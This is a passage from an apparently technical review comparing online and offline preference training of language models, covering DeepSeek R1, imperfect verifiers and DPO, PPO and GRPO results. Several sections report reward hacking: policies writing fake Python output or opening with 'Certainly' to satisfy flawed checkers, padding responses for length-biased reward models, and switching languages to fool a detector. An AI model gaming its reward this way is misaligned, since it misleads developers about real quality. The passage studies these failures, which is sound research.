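DeepSeek also chose tasks that suited the method and, like Lanchantin and colleagues, left out mathematical proofs. R1-Zero did poorly at what its reward did not measure. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and its writing performance was limited.

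To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. That last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards and general prompts only in the final 400. Those 400 steps equal about 4% of the steps R1-Zero trained for on rule-based rewards.

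DeepSeek kept this part short because it found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This happened even though DeepSeek had taken some care in building the reward model. An earlier model judged each of the 66,000 pairs of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs with small differences and kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length.

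The short stage still seems to have been worthwhile. During the second reinforcement learning stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose by less than two points. Some of the chat gain may be an artefact, because an AI judge scores both chat benchmarks and DeepSeek labelled its reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 may partly have learned to write answers that this kind of judge scores highly. DeepSeek stopped early because it did not trust preference rewards for longer, not because they had no effect. It describes scaling up reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing as an open challenge.

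### Checkers make mistakes too

Online training does not need a perfect checker, and the ones used for maths are often wrong. For example, a checker that compares text may reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored answer is (6 − e²)/6e², although the two are equal.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to re-mark 226,000 solutions that a widely used maths checker had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. In the paper's own training runs, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses. Early in training, it found no correct solution to half of the questions, although the true share was nearer 35%, so the policy got no signal from many questions that it could sometimes solve. These errors slowed learning but did not prevent it.

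If a checker gives the wrong mark at random 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. If the probability of a wrong mark is p, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2p. Individual updates become less reliable, but the policy can still raise its average reward only by answering correctly more often. Over many updates the errors tend to cancel out, unless p reaches one half and the gap disappears.

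Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They corrupted the test results during training. In their main experiment, they inverted all the results for a group of responses with probability p. This reverses the sign of each advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% at p = 0.2 and 20% at p = 0.4.

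With correct marks, the model's score, roughly the share of tests it passed, rose from 0.49 to 0.89. When the marks were inverted in up to 20% of groups, the final score stayed within one percentage point of 0.89. It was two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are rough (at 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better). Corrupting the marks on individual responses seemed to do more damage than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the score by about four points, but this result comes from just two runs.

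These errors were new each time the model met a problem, so there was no pattern for it to learn. Plesner and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which a language model judged the code by reading it and predicting whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.87. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 after 39 steps, then fell to 0.65 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This looks like over-optimisation, but the cause is uncertain because there was only one run per judge.

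### Errors that a policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a systematic error also depends on another feature of the question or response, such as its format or a particular word, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

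The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the true score. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
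| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

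Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That slightly understates the problem for OLMo, which was still 13 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. But systematic false positives (wrong answers that the checker accepts) did far more harm.

Accepting near misses caused a plateau. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting almost every response, so the policy had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The "Certainly" rule had a similar effect. The models learned to open with the word and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly, but got no further reward for improving.

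The "python" rule made the models worse than before training. The checker rewarded both the word and the behaviour that came with it, so the models wrote something resembling a Python program and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much better or worse than average a model's responses containing a given phrase actually were. They then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, each in a separate training run. Rewarding a common phrase usually produced a plateau if the phrase went with good answers, but produced a collapse if it went with bad ones. A rare phrase that went with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit it. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" went with similarly poor answers, but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and the second in 5.9%.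 Rewarding the first reduced accuracy to about 2%, while rewarding the second left it at 89%.

The damage depends on the model being trained as well as the checker. A third model, already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two did not affect it.

The checker's initial error rate also doesn't reliably predict how well training will go. When the researchers had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the true value instead of both, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. They also tested a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, which was nearly all of them. Training started slowly but recovered as Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector.

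False positives did less harm when they were less consistent. If wrong answers containing "python" got full marks only half the time, training was close to normal. A correct answer then received twice as much reward on average as a wrong one containing the word, whereas under the original rule both received the same.

### Judges with similar accuracy and different results

These experiments used planted errors and tasks with known answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* comes closer to subjective rewards, using 12 AI judges to mark responses to medical, legal and financial questions against rubrics. Separate copies of Qwen models were trained on each judge's marks, and three stronger models then scored the results. The averages partly support the subtitle's description of training as "robust to erroneous rewards". Two inexpensive choices of judge gave results 1.0 and 2.7 points below those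 from the best available judge, at about 1% of the stronger models' grading cost.

In individual runs, however, a judge that agreed more often with the stronger models did not always produce a better policy. On hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.16 before training. Training with a Gemma judge that agreed with the stronger models on 79% of verdicts raised the score to 0.34, but training with a small Qwen judge that agreed on 77% lowered it to 0.08. Training with LFM2, which agreed on only 52%, raised the score from 0.16 to 0.21.

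The Qwen judge was the same model that the policy had started from, but that can't fully explain the drop, because two smaller policies also ended below their starting scores with this judge. The researchers did not find the cause, and they did not test whether the policies were exploiting the judges' biases. Two judges with nearly the same measured accuracy still produced opposite results, so, as in the arithmetic experiments, average accuracy on a fixed set of responses did not predict the outcome of training.

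### What this requires of a subjective reward

Online training can work even if its checker makes some mistakes, so it may still be possible for tasks like writing a condolence letter, which have no infallible checker. Disagreement between human raters does not necessarily prevent it either. If InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about a quarter of the time for reasons unrelated to any feature of the responses, those disagreements would behave much like random errors.

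A shared bias is more dangerous. Suppose an AI judge gives high scores to any reply that opens with "I'm so sorry for your loss". It may look accurate on stored replies, because many good ones open that way. If the arithmetic results carry over, online training would teach the model to open every reply with the phrase, and the judge's scores would then do little to distinguish replies that helped the user write the speech from those that didn't.

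The errors in a subjective reward therefore have to be small enough that better responses still score higher on average. Most importantly, they must not be learnable, meaning no feature the policy can easily produce should reliably earn a high score by itself. Testing the reward on stored responses can estimate the size of the errors, but it can easily miss a learnable one, because the responses that exploit it may not exist until training produces them.

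## Does online training beat offline training when the reward is only a learned score?

In the cleanest comparison available, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same chat model offline, semi-online and online against the same reward model, and the models that trained on fresh responses scored far higher. Later results are more mixed. A Swiss project got better chat scores from offline training, and researchers in Copenhagen saw no gain from online training on Danish tasks. Differences in data and settings probably explain much of the disagreement. The size of online training's advantage is uncertain because AI judges produced nearly all of the chat scores.

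### The same reward at different values of s

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They took 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. The model generated several responses to each message, and Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, scored them. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, while GRPO used the scores directly.

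In the offline run, the starting model generated the responses, and Athene-RM-8B ranked them as it did in the online runs. The main difference between the DPO runs is therefore how recent the responses are.

The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. For AlpacaEval, they used the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses. They also trained separate models on maths problems with an answer checker, and the table shows those results beside the chat results.

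| Training | MATH500 (maths models) | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not run | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
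| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.4 points and online DPO by 30.8, so offline training achieved about a quarter of the online gain. That share was a little under half on the other chat measures and between 44% and 56% on the three maths tests. Fresh responses were therefore at least as useful for chat, where the reward was a learned score, as for maths, where it came from a checker.

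Semi-online training got most of the benefit of fully online training. Refreshing the generating copy of the model every ten updates (s = 10) gave an AlpacaEval score within two points of fully online DPO. On Arena-Hard, the semi-online version scored seven points lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but the gap was under one point with GPT-4-1106. The choice of algorithm mattered much less than how fresh the responses were. Online DPO beat GRPO on most of the chat measures and lost to it on one.

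At s = 100, the chat runs were too unstable to use, although the same interval gave the best result on two of the three maths tests. The learned reward may not explain this difference, because the runs also used different settings. The chat runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the maths DPO runs, and never refreshed the reference policy. They also had only 1,000 prompts, in batches of 32, so they went through every prompt about three times in the 100 updates before the generating copy changed.

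The gap between online and offline training might be smaller with many more prompts and a single pass through them. A full run of 1,500 updates used each prompt about 47 times. The online policy learned from new responses on every pass, while the offline policy kept learning from the starting model's responses. The gap might also differ for other starting models, since Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one.

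Responses grew longer during the online and semi-online chat runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher, which the policy learned to exploit. From each run, they picked the saved version with the highest length-adjusted reward. This kept the versions with the most bloated responses out of the results, but training still rewarded length.

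### PPO, DPO and GRPO on chat

Earlier comparisons found much smaller differences. In 2024, most comparisons of PPO with DPO used ground-truth rewards or small synthetic problems. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a wider range of tasks, using a 13-billion-parameter model and five sets of preference pairs. They ran DPO on each set, and PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

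PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than the offline method's. It scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. We can't attribute these differences to fresh responses alone, because PPO also added a separate reward model and a value function. When the same institute repeated the comparison for *Tülu 3*, PPO scored slightly lower.

Better reward models did little to help PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained one on a larger mixture of data, which raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it was slightly worse on average than the one trained with the original reward model. Increasing the reward model to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on school maths problems from 53% to 58%, but added only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. As with the rubric judges in the previous section, accuracy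 on stored responses poorly predicted how well a scorer would work in training.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on small Llama and Qwen models that wrote out their reasoning before replying to everyday requests. A reward model scored only the reply. For the funeral speech, for example, the model could first reason about whether the user wanted a draft or a question about their father, but the reward would depend only on its reply.

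All three algorithms worked, and GRPO worked best. The experiment does not include ordinary offline training, because Bhaskar and colleagues sampled the pairs for DPO from the policy itself. With GRPO, the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reasoned before replying scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2, while a matched version that replied directly scored 45.6. The results suggest that a learned reward can support the kind of training that made DeepSeek-R1-Zero successful.

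### Better chat scores from offline training

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models from a group of Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre. While developing the models, Xu, Turki and colleagues compared offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two (*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, 2026). The averages in the table cover many skills, including maths, coding and general knowledge. AI judges gave the scores in the chat columns.

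| DPO training | 8B model: average | 8B model: AlpacaEval | 70B model: average | 70B model: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 20.4 | 54.0 | 19.5 |
| Offline | 54.0 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 39.5 |
| Online | 54.6 | 38.6 | 55.5 | 24.2 |
| Online, with offline pairs added to each batch | 55.5 | 41.1 | 55.6 | 24.4 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 49.4 | not in this test | not in this test |

On chat, offline training won by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. This appears to conflict with the result of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline data was very different. For Apertus, 24 other models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters answered every prompt, and each pair consisted of the best and worst responses. The preferred responses therefore came mostly from models far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter one that learned from them. During online training,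 the policy could learn only from responses it could already write. Offline training may have won because it gave the model better examples to copy.

The Apertus recipe also uses different judges for offline and online training. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the offline responses on four qualities, while a 27-billion-parameter one scored the online responses on helpfulness alone. In the team's tests, the smaller, newer judge was at least as accurate on three judging benchmarks, so the change of judge probably isn't the main cause.

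Response length is a more likely explanation for the larger model. Offline training doubled its average response from 253 to 501 tokens, while online training shortened it slightly to 231. The online run also used settings chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the previous 70-billion-parameter Apertus, those settings had cut responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3, so this run is a poor test of how well online training can do.

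Online training did better on some measures that depend less on a judge's taste. The larger model's score for following instructions stayed at 88.5 with online training but fell to 84.1 with offline training. Online training also cut its rate of degenerate output, such as endless repetition, from 10.6% to 2.2%, while offline training did not change it.

In an early set of runs that the team meant to be online, a programming mistake caused all the responses to come from the starting policy. The best of these runs still gained 4.4 points on average over the starting model, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on the other models' responses. This 0.7-point lead is about the same as that of properly online training in the table. For Apertus, then, the small advantage on the overall average may come from learning from the model's own responses, or from better settings, and might not require new responses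 from the model as it trains.

Xu and colleagues eventually used online DPO alone for the smaller Apertus model and offline DPO followed by online DPO for the larger one.

### The Danish result

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found in *CROCO* that online DPO did worse than offline DPO, and they attribute this to the reward model. They were studying whether preference training works across languages when the reward model is built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. For the offline run, EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and each preference pair combined the best response with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. For the online run, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them.

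On seven Danish tests, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the starting model by step 200 and held that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and was more erratic. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy exploiting the reward model's errors, a feedback loop that had long made online training look risky for chat.

Online training would be riskier if the reward model judged Danish poorly. On a multilingual test, the reward model picked the better response about 88% of the time on average across 23 languages, and 90% to 91% of the time in German, Dutch and four other European languages. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for Danish. But the same reward model also ranked the Danish responses for the offline run, and the policy improved in that run. Poor judgment of Danish can therefore explain the result only if the reward model was good enough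 on the starting model's responses and became misleading as the policy changed. Rising reward scores alongside flat test scores would support this explanation, but the published comparison includes only the test scores. Running the same comparison in English would help separate the effect of language from that of online training.

Using an external reward model can't be the whole problem either, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and got large gains. The smaller number of responses may have mattered. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is about 1.8, so the online run probably had weaker examples to learn from.

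The tests are also a poor match for the question because none of them measures whether a reply is helpful. They cover reading comprehension, grammar, word meanings, inference, idioms and knowledge for the Danish citizenship exam. Differences of half a point on them are hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from a smaller model, its Danish average rose by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 when they trained it on its own responses. In five of the six other languages, its own responses gave the better result, which is the paper's general finding. Zhang and colleagues describe their comparison of online and offline training as suggestive, and it covers one method in one language.

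### What chat training does to reasoning

Online training against a chat reward can damage other abilities. After Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model with online DPO on only WildChat prompts, its score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on MATH500 and from 23.7 to 15.0 on AMC23, a set of math competition problems.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran PPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no supervised fine-tuning for chat, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2, although only 4.4% of those prompts were about maths. Training on maths problems with an answer checker raised it to 79.8.

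The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Lanchantin and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| MATH500 before and after chat training | 47.4 and 35.0 | 71.6 and 79.2 |
| Algorithm | Online DPO | PPO |
| Chat prompts | 1,000 from WildChat | 5,000 from UltraFeedback |
| Reward model | Athene-RM-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
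| Weight updates | Up to 1,500 | 240 |
| Longest response allowed in training | 1,024 tokens | 3,072 tokens |
| Version tested | The one with the best chat reward | The last one |

The most obvious explanation for the maths gain is the starting model. A base model can often solve a problem but rambles or never finishes, so almost any training that rewards a coherent answer can help. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Base hit the length limit in about a quarter of its responses before chat training and in 1.4% afterwards. Yin and colleagues argue that the maths gain reflects better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% and formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted endless repetition as a reasoning error, so part of the improvement could still come from learning to finish an answer.

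Starting from a base model can't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, and its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2. With 500 problems, a gain that size could be partly luck, but a 12-point fall would have been obvious. They also gave chat training to a model fresh from online maths training, and its score rose from 79.8 to 83.2. When Lanchantin and colleagues used the same order, the score fell from 58.7 to 33.3.

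The remaining possible explanations are the reward model, the prompts and the amount of training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may partly recognise correct reasoning. On their maths prompts, replacing the answer checker with the reward model lowered the MATH500 score by only one point. Athene-RM-8B may be worse at recognising correct reasoning, and because it prefers longer responses, it could have rewarded padding. The UltraFeedback prompts may also have helped, since a third of them came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks that often have definite answers. Lanchantin and colleagues made about six times as many updates at the same learning rate and chose which version to test by its chat reward alone, so nothing in the process guarded against a decline in maths performance. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

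Both groups found that mixing the two kinds of prompt avoids the problem. Lanchantin and colleagues' mixed run scored 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to or above the scores from training on either task alone. When they trained in separate stages, the order mattered. Chat followed by maths scored 54.7 on MATH500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while maths followed by chat gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, but lowered the maths score.

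Maths training is a poor substitute for chat training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it raised the AlpacaEval score only from 32.0 to 36.2, and Yin and colleagues found that it raised a smaller Llama model's score only from 20.8 to 23.3. Yin and colleagues' Qwen base model gained much more from maths, rising from 4.3 to 29.9, but it reached 61.2 when trained with chat prompts and a reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their own models on chat and found that several well-known reasoning models trained mainly on maths scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing.

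### AI judges on both sides

In most of these experiments, one AI model scores the responses during training and another scores them in the test. If both overrate a confident tone or tidy lists, training will make these more common and raise the test score, even if the responses are no more useful to users. Offline training has the same problem, but online training usually raises the reward further, so a shared bias would exaggerate online training's advantage.

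Some of the chat scores may overstate how good the models are. After online DPO on 1,000 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 62.8%, compared with 43.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. So little training is unlikely to have made the small model a better assistant than one nearly nine times its size. During online training, Bhaskar and colleagues' best model rose from 34.5 to 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 24.8 to 22.1 on IFBench, where programs check whether a response follows precise instructions.

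The choice of judge affects the size of the effect more than its direction. Yin and colleagues found that chat training beat maths training by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval when a Qwen model judged the responses, and by 13.0 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that offline DPO did much worse than online DPO with both of their judges. This is somewhat reassuring, but judges from different companies can favour the same kinds of reply, and neither group had people rate the trained models' replies. Length control corrects for only one known bias.

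The maths results are the best reason to think that the online advantage doesn't come only from the judges. A program checked the maths answers in both training and testing, and online DPO still beat offline DPO by five points on MATH500. Fresh responses evidently help a model improve on whatever the reward measures. We don't know how much of the 23-point gap on AlpacaEval would remain if people chose between the replies.

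## Why would fresh responses help if they bring no new human judgement?

Standard RLHF and offline DPO can start from the same human preference pairs, but RLHF then scores thousands of new responses that no person has read. A reward model fitted to those pairs produces all the scores, so they add no new human judgement, yet online training often works better. The most likely reason is that a network can learn to judge responses from a limited number of pairs more easily than it can learn to write good ones. Training on fresh responses then lets the policy use more of what the reward model has learned.

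*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases the puzzle on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it. Fitting a reward model to the pairs can lose information but not add any, and sampling from the policy cannot add any either. The puzzle applies only to learned rewards. When a program tests new code, each result is new evidence about what works. The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues doesn't address the puzzle directly, because a ready-made reward model labelled their offline pairs as well as their online ones.

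### Same pairs, same loss, different responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this question in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, treated its choices as correct, and relabelled every pair in the data with them. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs and used it to rank responses the policy wrote during training.

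The policy also had 770 million parameters. Both kinds of training used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. A policy's score was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's response to a strong baseline's.

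Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since one method might otherwise look better only because it had moved the policy further. At a given divergence, online training generally scored higher, and its best score was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for the other two. Offline training had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used one fixed configuration.

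### Five possible explanations

The online policy may have done better simply because it trained on more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them to train a new policy offline. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run almost exactly, because the new policy starts from the same weights and receives the same updates. In random order, they were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that semi-online training works when the responses are only a few updates old.

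Another possibility is that the stored responses were too poor. The researchers had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model. Pairing an early online policy's response with a later one's did not help much either. Having at least one response in each pair from the starting model, as in the first steps of online training, seemed to matter more.

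This is hard to reconcile with the high chat scores that Apertus got from offline training on other models' responses. The Apertus policies were at least ten times as large and were trained on more varied data, and either difference might explain the conflict.

The third hypothesis was that offline policies write worse because they are worse at telling good responses from bad. A policy can judge two responses by picking the one with the higher log-ratio, Δ(y). Offline policies picked the right response in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90%. But online policies, which wrote the best responses, scored slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Among the offline policies, judging accuracy correlated little with writing quality.

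Training can lower the DPO or IPO loss without making the preferred response more probable. In these experiments, the preferred responses in the stored pairs became less probable during training, and the drop was largest offline. The rejected responses became even less probable, so the policy was learning to rank the pairs while moving its probability to other responses. An online policy trains on responses it is already likely to write, and those responses change as it learns from each batch, so it never has a fixed set of pairs to learn.

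Tang and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the better of two responses instead of comparing them. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well or slightly better. Training on shuffled online pairs also matched online training, so variety may explain more of the difference when a model learns by imitation.

Finally, the researchers tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, and they could not tell whether it would close. Even their largest policy is small by current standards.

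### Responses outside the data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use an example to show what can go wrong offline. There are three possible responses, and the data contains one pair, in which response 1 beats response 2.

| Probability of each response | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
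| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for responses 1 and 2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy can therefore have zero loss while giving 90% of its probability to response 3, which nobody judged. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the reference policy never produces response 3 and the KL penalty would be infinite.

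A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so PPO can also move towards a response that its reward model overrates. The penalty only discourages this. In a larger artificial example with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

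Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example depends on unrealistic assumptions, including a preference so certain that only an unbounded reward could produce it. They show that DPO can fail without those assumptions if the data has poor coverage. Coverage compares how often a policy writes a response with how often the source of the stored data writes it:

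π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

Here μ is the distribution that produced the stored responses, and C is a constant. Suppose the policy produces a certain reply 10% of the time and μ produces it once in a million attempts. The ratio is then 100,000, and the stored pairs will almost never contain evidence about that reply.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, meaning the bound must hold for every possible policy. Online RLHF needs the bound to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. Global coverage is unrealistic for open-ended writing because there are so many possible replies. The weaker condition isn't guaranteed either. With a KL divergence of 1, the ratio for a reply that the policy writes 10% of the time can still reach about 22,000, so the proof also assumes that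 C is reasonably small.

Online training needs less coverage because it samples from the current policy, so it can measure the KL penalty directly. DPO's loss uses only stored responses, and Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy's KL divergence can be infinite when coverage is partial.

They therefore propose a hybrid, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and samples fresh responses only to measure and limit the KL divergence. Neither a person nor a reward model scores the fresh responses. HyPO beat DPO on summarisation and on general chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Fresh responses therefore help partly because they show how far the policy has moved, which can be measured without judging their quality. But Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap with online training.

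### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on real tasks. Their iterative DPO repeatedly generates responses, labels them with a reward model, and trains on the resulting pairs. For code, they used tests instead of the reward model.

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
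| Safety dialogue: safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dialogue: helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Competitive programming: problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On the first dialogue task, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO without new human labels. When GPT-4 compared replies, it preferred PPO in 42% of cases and offline DPO in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 36% of its comparisons with iterative DPO and lost 28%. These differences are modest and combine the effect of fresh responses with that of the algorithm.

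The safety results show how much offline DPO depends on its data. When DPO started from a model that had never trained on this kind of conversation, the resulting policy gave safe replies only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe replies before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both replies were safe raised it to the 95.8% in the table. But the policy became less helpful, perhaps because the removed pairs had trained it to choose the more helpful of two safe replies.

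The programming result is dramatic, but it does little to explain why fresh responses help without new human judgement, because tests gave PPO new information about every program it wrote. PPO needed careful tuning for code. On another programming benchmark, a basic version solved 18.0% of the easiest problems, compared with 38.6% for the model it started from and 44.4% for the tuned version. On dialogue, however, the basic version scored 0.706, well above offline DPO.

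### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that, in theory, online and offline training should find equally good policies whatever the data covers. If they are right, poor coverage can't fully explain why fresh responses help. Their proof treats a policy as a reward function that scores each response by its log-probability. If the policies and the reward models can express exactly the same reward functions, fitting either to the preference pairs gives the same best fit. Reinforcement learning then turns the fitted reward model into its optimal policy, which is the same policy that offline training finds directly.

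The proof assumes perfect optimisation, and the version with a reference policy also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. The three-response example doesn't meet these conditions, because the policy that gives response 3 a probability of 0.9 corresponds to an infinite reward for that response, which no ordinary reward model can output. Representation seems to matter in imitation learning too. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that offline imitation already matches the expert on reasoning tasks when the student model can represent the expert's policy.

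Swamy and colleagues tested the theory by training small Pythia models to summarise forum posts. They used the same DPO loss, settings, human pairs and starting model for offline and online training, and built each reward model from the same network as the policy, with one added layer. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones. The win rates below come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

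| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO on human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| "Online" DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| "Online" DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

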